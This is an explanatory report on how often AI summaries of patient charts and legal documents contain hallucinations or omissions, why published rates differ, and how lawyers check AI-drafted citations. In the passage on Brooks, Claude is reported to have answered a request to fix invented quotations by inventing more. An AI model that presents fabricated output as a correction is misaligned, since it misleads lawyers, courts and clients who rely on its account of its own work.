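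An automatic checker compared 719 of the system's summaries with the patients' records. On average, a summary contained 0.73 hallucinations, meaning statements with no support in the passages the checker retrieved, and 1.60 inaccuracies, meaning statements that contradicted those passages. Half of the summaries had at most one such error, so the rest must have averaged several. People who reviewed the errors from an earlier pilot mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers such as laboratory values, actions credited to the wrong person, and wrong guesses about the overall plan, such as mistaking tests for a lung problem for heart tests.

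Shah and colleagues measured errors only in summaries, which made up about 30% of user requests. There is no comparable figure for short factual questions. Short answers might be safer because they contain fewer statements, or more dangerous because a doctor who asks about chemotherapy and is told "none recorded" has no cited passage to check. ChatEHR did not yet attach citations automatically, though Stanford planned to add them.

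Duke University's health system tested a similar assistant, Scout, which links every claim to the passage behind it. Across 70 tasks, an automatic checker flagged an average of 0.38 hallucinations and 0.34 inaccuracies per output. Gao, Balu and colleagues then checked all 187 claims in five of the outputs by hand (*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*). The checker had flagged 17 of these claims as unsupported, but the chart supported 11 of them, and two more were true but lacked a proper citation. The remaining four were wrong, or about 2% of the 187 claims, compared with 9% by the checker's count.

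The four included cases where Scout had relied on old information that a newer note contradicted, the same mistake as "Takes warfarin". Five outputs is a very small sample, and these averaged more than four times as many flags as the full set, so they may have been unusually long or difficult. If Stanford's checker raised false alarms as often as Duke's, ChatEHR's 2.33 errors per summary would fall to about 0.8. Nobody has reported a hand check that would show whether it does, and neither hospital's automatic count includes omissions.

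Duke also ran a randomised trial of the work clinicians produced with Scout. Twenty clinicians and other staff each completed ten tasks based on real charts, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record alone. They could check Scout's output before handing in their work. The typical task took 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without, a reduction of 37.6%. Senior physicians, who did not know whether participants had used Scout, scored the work from 0 to 10.

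| | Change in score with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to 0.61 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to 0.43 |

Completeness improved, even though omissions are the usual weakness of AI summaries, because people searching a long chart under time pressure also miss things. An assistant that finds most of those things can make the finished work more complete than an unaided search would. Shah and colleagues give an example from Stanford, where about 70 stains of a lymph node biopsy had not identified the cancer. ChatEHR found that the record contained an earlier diagnosis from another hospital, which led the pathologists to a definite answer.

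Companies that sell electronic record systems have released less evidence. Kahl and colleagues tested Epic's built-in chart summariser at UC San Diego in August and September 2024. Ten physicians commented on 147 summaries. Reviewers sorted the comments and found 46 about missing information and five about hallucinated or erroneous information. These counts are not error rates, because a physician could overlook a mistake or comment several times on one summary.

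In one of the five, a cardiology note described a narrowed heart valve as severe and the summary called it moderate, according to the physician's comment. Such a change could affect whether a doctor refers the patient for surgery.

The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words, including its own output. One physician complained that it could fit just two notes. Current models can handle far more text, but the tool also left out facts, such as a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, from notes that fit within its limit.

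### When the record itself is wrong

A summary can be faithful to a record that is wrong. Suppose an AI scribe mishears a patient and lists an aspirin allergy, as one product did in tests by Fox and colleagues, and the clinician signs the note. If another system summarises the chart a year later and includes "allergic to aspirin", any check against the record will confirm that the summary is faithful. Grolleau and colleagues make a similar point about checkers that treat the whole record as true, since a record can be noisy or out of date.

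The summary can also make the error harder to notice. In the chart, the allergy appears in one note with a date and an author, perhaps near an older prescription for aspirin that the patient took without trouble. A one-page summary states the allergy without this context. If the hospital files the summary in the chart, the next reader finds the allergy in two places and may take the second as confirmation of the first.

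Language models do not reliably flag false information in a patient's chart. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes an experiment from February 2026 in which researchers added one false recommendation to real discharge notes and gave the notes to language models. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance. Mo and colleagues found much the same when they put made-up treatments into reports of clinical trials.

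When an AI summary repeats an error in the patient's record, this is partly because developers ask the model to stick to the record. ChatEHR's developers instruct its model to use only facts from the patient's notes and not to fill gaps with general medical knowledge. That is a sensible way to reduce fabrication, but a model needs general medical knowledge to recognise that a dose is ten times too high. One solution is to provide a summary that sticks to the record and a separate, labelled list of entries that look wrong. Silently correcting the dose would be worse than repeating it, because the reader would not learn that the chart still contains the error and that a nurse may be following it.

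Some errors can be spotted without outside knowledge because the record contradicts itself. A summary of the invented chart could state that the ward note of 5 March lists warfarin although cardiology stopped it the day before. This is more faithful than listing only warfarin or only apixaban, and the doctor can see what to check. But a summary that reported every conflict in a long chart would soon be as tiring to read as the chart. Conflicts about current drugs and allergies seem worth reporting, while two different heights probably aren't.

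A plausible error that appears only once is much harder to detect. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, give the example of a doctor who mentions the return of a cancer, calling it "unlikely", only because the patient keeps asking about it. An AI system might treat this as a diagnosis that the doctor is seriously considering.

To test whether such errors carry over into later summaries, the researchers took records from 300 real hospital stays and had a model add an unsupported possible diagnosis to a note. Other models then wrote the hospital course, which summarizes what happened during the stay. The main model included the added diagnosis 24.6% of the time when it was a condition that often occurs alongside the patient's illness, and 16.1% of the time when it was not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Summaries that included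 the diagnosis nearly always still described it as a possibility. Standard scores for overall summary quality did not detectably change, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would not notice the errors.

Some of the planted diagnoses were not errors. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged that the record did not support the added diagnosis in 14. Seven of those 14 diagnoses appeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of them would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The models tested were fairly small ones that a hospital can run on its own computers, and the leading commercial models might do better or worse.

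Liu and colleagues also tested how a buildup of AI summaries in the chart affects later summaries. They inserted AI summaries until these made up half of the record, and compared the results with records padded to the same length with text copied from human notes. With the AI summaries, the next summary's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5, a modest effect about half as large as the ordinary variation between runs. Having a model reword the copied notes made no difference, so the cause was the content of the summaries, not their style. A likely reason is that each summary omits some detail, and a model that relies on it omits the same detail again.

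If so, hospitals could label AI summaries in the chart and leave them out of the input for new summaries. Little would be lost, because an unedited summary should contain nothing that the original notes lack. A discharge summary that a doctor has corrected would be harder to leave out, since the correction may be the only place in the record where the right drug appears.

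## Why do published error rates differ so much?

Published hallucination rates for AI summaries of medical text range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Some of this variation comes from real differences between models, products and documents. But researchers also count errors differently, which can change a rate just as much. A checker can find errors in 28% or 97% of the same AI-drafted notes, depending on the checker's instructions.

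### From sentences to whole notes

The lowest figure, 1.47%, is the share of sentences in medical notes that had no support in the consultation transcript. It comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which 50 doctors checked 450 notes of simulated consultations, nearly all written by GPT-4. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found no support for 191 of the 12,999 sentences. They also found that 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%, were relevant but missing from the notes.

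A doctor signs whole notes, so the share of notes with an error matters more in practice. The calculation from the first section gives that share for any claim-level rate *p* and number of claims *n*, if errors are independent:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The notes averaged 29 sentences. With *p* = 1.47% and *n* = 30, the formula gives about 36%, which is close to the 31.3% of notes with errors in the census of three scribes by Fox and colleagues. The match is partly luck, because the census also counted omissions and misplaced text, but the two results don't conflict, even though 31.3% is more than twenty times 1.47%.

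The formula worked well for the Luxembourg study of legal questions. GPT-4's answers about the GDPR, written with keyword search, averaged 13.5 claims each, and 2.9% of the claims were unsupported. The formula predicts that 33% of such answers contain at least one unsupported claim, and the study found 31%.

Errors in consultation notes tend to cluster, so more notes are free of errors than if the errors were spread at random. A scribe that treats a phone call as a clinic visit may invent three examination findings in one note and none in the next. Fox and colleagues found between 265 and 529 separate errors in 565 notes, depending on how duplicates are merged. If those errors were scattered at random, 37% to 61% of the notes would contain at least one.

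The errors that Asgari and colleagues counted were clustered too. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each. One experiment, in which GPT-4 listed the facts in each transcript and then wrote the note from that list, produced 54 hallucinations by itself. Applying the formula to that experiment separately lowers the estimate for all 450 notes from about 35% to 31%, assuming notes of average length. Clustering within the other experiments would lower it further.

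The 1.47% is therefore an average over very different methods. One of the best produced three hallucinations in 25 notes, while another produced 54. All the authors worked for Tortus, which was using the experiments to improve its note-writing product and rejected the method with 54 hallucinations. In another experiment, notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions.

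The two headline percentages also make omissions look rarer than they were. The omission rate is a share of all transcript sentences, about 110 per consultation, including small talk that no note would contain. Notes averaged 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations each. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely to be "major", meaning that it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment (44%, against 17% of omissions). But because omissions were so much more common, the doctors found 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

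Whether studies disagree about omissions can also depend on the unit used. Omissions made up a much smaller share of errors in the census by Fox and colleagues than in earlier audits. But 15.4% of the notes in the census had at least one omission, close to the 18% that doctors reported in the UC Davis pilot.

The share of notes with hallucinations can depend on how many unsupported claims a note is allowed. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports this share for nursing notes in two ways. On the strict count, a note fails if any claim lacks support. On the relaxed count, it fails only if less than 95% of its claims have support, so a note with 20 claims could include one invented allergy and still pass.

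### The same notes under two instructions

Researchers also have to decide what counts as an error. To measure how much this matters, Fox and colleagues reviewed 115 of their 565 notes again. Claude Opus 5 had first proposed 1,295 errors in these notes that it considered important enough to pursue. The same model then judged them again with the same transcripts and settings but a new instruction.

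In the original count, the model had to reject a proposed error if it was uncertain or could defend the note at all. In the second, it had to keep any proposed error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one. The second instruction, which Fox and colleagues call lenient, is lenient towards the proposed errors and therefore stricter on the scribes.

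| Checker | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if the note is defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if the note is defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Reject if the note is defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if a reviewer would want a correction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the new instruction, Claude Opus 5 changed its verdict on 902 of the proposed errors, always from rejecting to upholding. For example, the panel of models in the original count upheld only 4.3% of the proposed errors that involved text under the wrong heading, because a note with the right fact in the wrong section is easy to defend. Claude Opus 5 upheld 88.5% of them under the new instruction, because a reviewer would still want to move the text.

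The choice of model had a large effect, though a smaller one than the instruction. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Combining the two with a tiebreaker gave nearly the same result as Claude Opus 5 alone. If a vendor says that several models checked its notes, a buyer therefore still knows little about how strict the check was.

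The true rate lies between 28% and 97%. The 28% figure misses real errors, since the two clinicians who reviewed a sample for the census judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. The 97% figure includes notes whose only faults are minor or arguable ones that a busy doctor might reasonably leave alone.

Human reviewers don't settle the question either. Fox and colleagues cite two 2026 preprints by Bergman and colleagues. In one, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were real, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. In the other, by employees of a scribe vendor, automated review found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the software may have flagged things they saw and accepted.

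### When does an inference count as an error?

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that strict checkers penalise good clinical writing. Their employer, Augnito, sells clinical documentation software. A language model wrote notes from 100 consultations, and an LLM judge checked them. When the judge flagged every claim that nobody had stated explicitly, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The rate fell to 9.1% when the judge accepted paraphrases, standard phrases and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw.

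Some of the first judge's flags were wrong. It rejected "lisinopril" because the transcript used the drug's brand name, Zestril, and "postprandial" because the patient had said "after I eat". The second judge could look up drug names and diagnoses in a medical knowledge base and compare each claim with facts from every section of the note. These changes probably removed many false alarms, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from accepting inferences.

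The second standard also allows statements that a doctor might not want to sign. In one published example, a patient has burning stomach pain. The doctor orders tests, stops the patient's ibuprofen and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach. The AI note adds a plan to consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persist, which the doctor never mentioned. The judge accepted this because guidelines recommend it. But the plan is still fabricated, even if it is good medicine, and the next doctor may assume that someone discussed it with the patient.

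The judge also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, although nobody in the transcript measures any. The same note records "smoked for about fifteen years" as a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, and a checker looking for reasonable inferences could easily miss that the patient never said how many packs.

Human annotators put the hallucination rate at 10.4%, and Vachhani and colleagues take this as support for the second standard. The support is weaker than it seems, because two reviewers can flag different claims and still arrive at the same rate.

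Contracts raise the same problem. The fourteen-month minimum in the first section, for example, follows from two clauses of the software contract. For lawyers, it may be best to label inferences separately, since those are the sentences whose reasoning they most need to check.

### General grounding tests

Buyers may also see scores from general tests of how closely models stick to a document. Vectara, which sells AI search software, runs one of the best known. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, and a detection model classifies each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries classified as inconsistent.

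CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* gives these rates from May 2026:

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

These rates cannot be compared with the leaderboard's older ones because Vectara now uses a larger and much harder set of articles. A model could look worse than its predecessor just because it was tested on the harder set.

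The rates also depend on the detector. If it wrongly flagged 5% of faithful summaries, false alarms would make up nearly half of a reported 10% hallucination rate. Tamber, Bao and colleagues work on the leaderboard themselves, but they acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that current detectors have limitations. Outsiders can't repeat the test, because the articles are unpublished. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the free version of the detector may also behave differently from the one used for the published scores. A hospital that ran the free version on its own notes could not safely compare the result with the leaderboard.

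Google's FACTS Grounding gives a model a document and a request, such as answering a question or writing a summary. Other models then judge whether the response addresses the request and whether the document supports everything in the response. The first check stops a model from scoring well with short, evasive answers. Some of the documents are legal or medical, so the test is more relevant to these professions than one based only on general articles. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google keeps some of the wider FACTS benchmark private so that developers can't tune their models to it. The article adds that independent replication would strengthen confidence in the rankings.

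Scores like these are weak evidence of how often a legal or clinical product will make errors. In both tests the model receives the right text, but a legal research tool can retrieve the wrong case and a medical scribe can mishear the name of a drug. The articles in these tests are also usually single finished texts, whereas a contract may have several amendments and a patient's chart may list a drug that another doctor has already stopped.

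The summary test also ignores most omissions. A model that wrote one safe sentence about each article would have a very low hallucination rate but be useless for writing a discharge summary. Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest hallucination rate of the four models above, yet it scored highest of nine models in Stanford's test on patient charts, which measured how many of the needed facts each answer included. A buyer who used the leaderboard to choose a model for reading charts could have rejected the one that did best on Stanford's test.

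### Advertised error rates

Some vendors advertise error rates far below any in the research. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records, put its rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones below one in 100,000, which is the same threshold.

The meaning of an error rate depends on its unit. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces Technologies had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 errors in total, while one per 100,000 statements would mean about 1,600 if each summary contained 30 statements.

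A rate this low is also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 has a severe error, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Asgari and colleagues believed their review of 450 notes was the largest manual evaluation of its kind up to 2025. A claim like the one from Pieces therefore probably depends on automatic checking, a narrow definition of "severe", or both.

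In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces after an investigation found the advertised rates "likely inaccurate". Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the state relied on its general law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces paid nothing, but it agreed to tell customers about known risks to patients and, when it advertises such metrics, to disclose what they mean or have a third party substantiate them.

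The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it sooner. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. No court ruled on the figures, so the settlement doesn't establish the real rate. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* points out that the settlement shows a state can act against a doubtful error rate without a special law on AI.

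An accurate number can also mislead. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant items in its notes, but counted an item as missing only if the gap was major or critical. Readers cannot tell this from the percentage alone. LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations had a similar weakness.

NHS England now requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. But its guidance sets no standard method for calculating the rate, according to Fox and colleagues. A hospital could therefore obtain rates from two suppliers and be unable to compare them.

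### Before comparing two rates

If one scribe vendor reports an error rate of 2% and another reports 20%, the second product may still be the better one. An independent 2% risk per sentence would put at least one error in about 45% of 30-sentence notes, so the second vendor's product would be far ahead if its 20% is a share of notes. A buyer should ask both vendors:

- What is the percentage a share of, and how long is a typical output?
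- Do omissions, reasonable inferences and minor errors count?
- Who or what checked the output, and what were the exact instructions?
- Which version of the product did the vendor test, on how many files, and who chose them?

The choice of files matters because most published tests use files from the same sources as those used to develop the system. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review in which only two of 30 medical summarisation studies tested the system on data from institutions or patient groups that had played no part in its development. Similarly, an error rate measured on short, standard contracts would be a poor guide to a law firm's file with handwritten changes and several amendments.

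Even complete answers may show only that the two rates are not comparable. A buyer can compare the products more reliably by running both on its own files and checking both sets of output the same way. The checking, at least, need not be expensive. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model calls for all 565 notes. But a small trial will not separate similar products. From a sample of 115 notes, Fox and colleagues could estimate only that between 20.5% and 36.6% of notes had an error. A buyer would need roughly 350 notes from each product to reliably tell one with errors in 30% of its notes from one with errors in 40%.

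Repeating the check under a second instruction shows whether the ranking depends on the standard. When Fox and colleagues did this, Scribe A had the lowest share of upheld errors under both instructions, but Scribes B and C swapped ranks. A clinic choosing between B and C would have to read the errors and decide which ones it could accept.

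## How do lawyers check AI work before they rely on it?

Someone has to compare the draft with its sources, because a published error rate can't show whether a particular citation is right. The full routine for a court filing has six steps, all of which predate AI.

| Step | What it catches | Does a link to the source help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the authority exists | Invented cases and statutes | Yes, if it opens a real legal database |
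| 2. Open it at the cited page | A wrong name, volume, page or year | Yes |
| 3. Search for the quoted words | Invented or altered quotations | Yes |
| 4. Read the holding | A reversed outcome, or a party's argument presented as the court's view | Barely, because the reading takes as long |
| 5. Check that it is still good law | Overruled cases and amended statutes | Only if the link also shows later history |
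| 6. Compare it with the proposition | A real, current case that doesn't support the sentence | Barely |

For step 5, American lawyers use a citator, a service such as Shepard's or KeyCite that lists later decisions about a case and flags any that undermine it. Lawyers can also catch many invented cases this way, because a citator has no entry for them. In *Couvrette*, the Oregon dispute that ended in penalties of about $110,200, three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. The court found that the lawyers had not checked the citations with a conventional citator, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

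A brief in a Louisiana injury claim shows why the later steps are necessary. In an order of 7 April 2026 in *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, Judge Jerry Edwards listed problems with the brief's use of seven cases. All seven cases are real, so step 1 would have caught nothing. Step 2 would have exposed three wrong page references, including one to a page about sanctions. Step 3 would have exposed seven quotations that do not appear in the six cases they were attributed to.

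The brief attached no false quotation to the seventh case, *Collins v. Wayne Corp.*, but cited it for a rule that courts exclude evidence of a person's earlier settlements or verdicts. The opinion has nothing to do with either, which someone would learn only by reading it. Edwards did keep the amount of the earlier verdict from the jury, so the brief's request was partly sound even though its citations weren't.

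Two of the seven quotations were close to the real text. The brief quotes "the policy behind Rule 408 is to encourage settlements", but the opinion says "purpose" instead of "policy". A search for the whole sentence would find nothing, but a search for the last few words would probably lead to the real sentence, which the lawyer could then quote correctly.

A paralegal can do the first three steps. In *Williams v. Honl* (April 2026), Oregon's appeals court wrote that cite checking "is not the type of work that requires a law degree", according to EDRM's *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (2026). The court still expected lawyers to think through the authorities themselves, as steps 4 and 6 require.

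Contracts need a different version of the routine. The lawyer first confirms that the file is the signed version and includes all the amendments, then reads the cited clause, looks up its defined terms and searches for exceptions. In the earlier example of the liability cap, reading clause 9.1 alone would seem to confirm the wrong answer of £200,000. Only a search for amendments would show that the cap had risen to 150%.

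### What surveys show

There seems to be no good figure for the share of lawyers who verify AI output. Surveys mostly cover use, policies and training, so they show what a firm has in place rather than what its lawyers do when a deadline is close. Many also come from companies that sell legal software.

One such vendor, 8am, surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in autumn 2025. The results appear in LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). General-purpose AI tools were in use by 69% of respondents, up from 31% a year earlier, but policies and training were much less common:

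| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Written AI policy, actively enforced | 9% |
| Informal or inconsistently enforced policy | 10% |
| Policy in development | 24% |
| No policy and no plans for one | 43% |
| Mandatory AI training for all staff | 11% |
| No training and no plans for any | 54% |

These figures probably make the profession look less careful than it is. Solo practitioners, who have little use for a written policy, made up 45% of the respondents. Law360, a news service that LexisNexis owns, surveyed 506 attorneys for *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026). Of those at law firms, 34% had received no AI training, either from their firm or elsewhere, down from 45% in 2025. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) reviews vendor surveys from Clio, Thomson Reuters and 8am, and reports that adoption is high while policies and training are still catching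 up.

Incorrect AI answers were the top concern among law firm lawyers in the Law360 survey. In a January 2026 survey of UK legal professionals by LexisNexis, also a vendor, 69% worried that new lawyers lack verification and source-checking skills (*AI literacy is the new standard. Are you meeting it?*).

Yet LexisNexis' *Scaling up* (2026) reports that 81% of UK lawyers feel more comfortable using AI grounded in legal sources, up from 65% at the start of 2024. LexisNexis sells such tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The Stanford and Yale study justifies some of this comfort, but a lawyer who feels comfortable may stop after step 1 and miss a misgrounded citation.

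The State Bar of Texas, which is not a vendor, found that AI use among the state's attorneys rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. Legal research was the most common use, reported by 53% of attorneys who use AI. Much of this work therefore needs the six steps, but the figures don't show how many attorneys follow them.

How lawyers check AI work becomes public mainly when a mistake gets through. In May 2026 a lawyer named Greaves had to explain false quotations in a motion about layoffs at the US disaster agency FEMA. According to his declaration, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*, he sent the AI draft to an associate for fact-checking and reviewed the cited cases "generally to confirm their applicability", but did not double-check the quotations. He had done a light version of steps 4 and 6 and skipped step 3, the quickest of the three.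 Such accounts come only from lawyers whose mistakes were noticed, so they can't show how common this kind of partial checking is.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's missed errors

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, had a written policy and mandatory training when it filed an emergency motion with errors, including AI hallucinations, in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026. Nine days later a partner, Andrew Dietderich, apologised to the judge for the errors in a letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026).

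The letter describes two safeguards that failed. The first was the firm's AI policy, which required lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools. The training taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything", but the people who prepared the motion did not follow the policy. The second was the firm's ordinary citation review, which also missed the errors.

Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found some of the errors. The list of corrections covered about three dozen, including a number of seemingly invented passages attributed to real cases, according to The Star's *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. For one case, the motion quoted a finding that the defendants' conduct had "obscured the disposition of estate assets". The corrected version refers only to a "cause for concern"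 that the company "may move or conceal assets", a weaker finding that gives the liquidators less support. Searching the case for the quoted words would have caught this error in a minute or two.

Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us'* (2026) suggests that people edit less strictly when an AI draft looks finished. This automation bias is plausible, but Dietderich's letter doesn't show that it happened here. He doesn't name the AI tool or explain who reviewed the citations. Time pressure could also explain the failure, since this was an emergency motion. Some of the motion's errors were apparently human, and the firm later found clerical mistakes in other filings that it doesn't blame on AI. The citation review may therefore have been weak whatever the source of the draft.

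In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine told a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations to create "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Clear procedures may not be enough, since Sullivan & Cromwell already had them. A firm could also name one person for each filing who must record that they opened every cited authority, because a missing record is easy to notice before the filing goes out.

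The opposing side can provide a further check. In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, Barago (2026) argues that lawyers should vet their opponents' citations as well as their own. Such vetting caught the mistake in this case, but the client of the firm that made it was still harmed. Above the Law estimates that the liquidators lost a couple of weeks.

### A chatbot's corrections to its own brief

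In *Brooks*, the plaintiff's lawyer, Paul Wilkins, used Claude to write a brief and had a law clerk review the draft, who found invented quotations. Wilkins told Claude about them, left it to correct them, and filed the new version without reviewing it. "Instead, Claude just made up more stuff," Edwards wrote in an order of 18 May 2026, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026). Edwards praised Wilkins's candour but fined him $1,000, noting that he knew the risks.

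A chatbot that is told a quotation is false can only guess again unless it can read the opinion. Wilkins could have made a good correction more likely by pasting in the real passages. He would still have needed to check the result, because a model that rewrites a paragraph can also change a citation that was correct.

AI editing can introduce errors into a brief that began with sound research. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinated Citations Created When Using Generative AI* (2025) describes a lawyer in *Green Building Initiative v. Green Globe* who found authorities on Westlaw and then used Microsoft's Copilot to fix grammar and badly phrased sentences. The filing ended up with false citations.

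The check therefore has to come after the last AI edit. If a lawyer polishes a draft after checking it, ordinary comparison software can list the changes, so only those passages need checking again. Wilkins has promised that "a human with a law degree" will make a final check of every citation and quotation. The timing of that check probably matters more than the degree, since the law clerk had already caught the false quotations in the first draft.

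Lowe's, the opposing party, accused Wilkins's whole firm of an "unchecked habit of misstating law" (Mealey's, *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing 'Systemic Issues'* (2026)). Wilkins asked the court to ignore the accusation, and the reported sanction was against him alone.

### Finding omissions in deposition summaries

All six steps start from something in the draft, so lawyers can't use them to find what the draft leaves out. This is a serious gap for summaries of depositions, the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype meant to fill it. Two of the researchers work at the University of New Hampshire and the third works at Nextpoint, a litigation software company that also funded the work.

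The prototype first uses a language model to list the transcript's key facts as short, self-contained sentences, which the researchers call nuggets. Each nugget comes with the page and line numbers that support it. The prototype then compares the summary with this list and marks each nugget as fully present, partly present or missing. The reviewer sees the missing ones and can click through to the testimony before deciding whether the summary needs them.

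The prototype also checks whether each citation in the summary supports its sentence. In one example, the summary mentions a "life insurance policy" valued at $10 million. The cited testimony supports the amount but doesn't specify life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. A hurried reader who saw "$10 million" on the cited page might well have accepted the sentence.

Farzi and colleagues designed the prototype for legal professionals assessing a case at an early stage. These users can improve one summary or compare two. In a comparison, the screen uses green to highlight facts that appear in both summaries and blue or yellow for facts that appear in only one, and it lists facts missing from both. A lawyer could use this to choose between a short chronological summary and a longer narrative one without reading the whole transcript twice.

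The researchers loaded the prototype with nine public deposition transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines each. They report no user tests or error rates, so it is unknown whether the tool helps lawyers find more omissions or saves them time.

Its main weakness is that a model writes the list of facts. If the model overlooks a witness's brief admission that she never read the contract, the admission won't be flagged as missing from the summary, and the reviewer may assume the summary is complete. The list could also be so long that the reviewer overlooks important gaps among trivial ones. Farzi and colleagues plan to let users add facts and mark some as vital, which would help a lawyer who already knows which facts matter most to the case. For a crucial witness, a lawyer would still be wise to read the transcript.

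### Can checking cost more than AI saves?

Above the Law argues that using AI to write a draft doesn't make the draft less work to check. It recommends that a junior lawyer print out the cases and check every line, and that a more senior lawyer then do the same. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Access at 83%, But Trust Issues Remain* (2026) quotes a survey in which 69.7% of AI outputs needed targeted edits or extensive rework. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a partner would probably also edit most drafts by a junior lawyer.

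Whether AI saves time overall depends on four quantities:

net saving = time without AI − (prompting and editing + checking + repairs).

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to research and write a brief that cites 20 authorities without AI. With AI, prompting and editing take one hour. For each authority, the lawyer then spends 5 minutes on the mechanical steps (confirming that it exists, checking the page and quotations, and running a citator) and 20 minutes reading the case and comparing it with the proposition. Checking all 20 takes 8 hours 20 minutes, which brings the total to 9 hours 20 minutes, so AI saves 40 minutes.

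If three of the authorities are wrong and each takes half an hour to replace, the total rises to 10 hours 50 minutes, which is longer than the work would have taken without AI. Links that cut the mechanical steps from 5 minutes to 2 for each authority would save an hour across all 20, so using AI would then save 10 minutes overall. Links can't save more than that because most of the checking time is spent reading.

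A lawyer who does only the mechanical steps finishes in 2 hours 40 minutes, not counting any repairs, and appears to save more than seven hours. Most of that saving comes from not reading the cases, which a lawyer writing the brief by hand would have read. This is probably why lawyers so often skip the reading.

The time saved depends heavily on how well the lawyer knows the field. A lawyer who had recently read 15 of the 20 cases could skip five hours of reading. With the links and the same three repairs, AI would then save 5 hours 10 minutes. A specialist may therefore gain far more from an AI draft than a lawyer new to the subject, although the newcomer has more reason to want one.

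The work of checking also depends on the task. Suppose an assistant reports that clause 31 of a 200-page agreement restricts a change of ownership. The lawyer can read clause 31 and confirm this in a few minutes, much faster than finding it unaided. If the assistant reports that the agreement has no such restriction, the lawyer has no clause to check and might have to read all 200 pages to confirm the answer. Many everyday uses need little checking against sources. In the 8am survey, 58% of those using general-purpose AI tools used them to draft correspondence and 54% to brainstorm.

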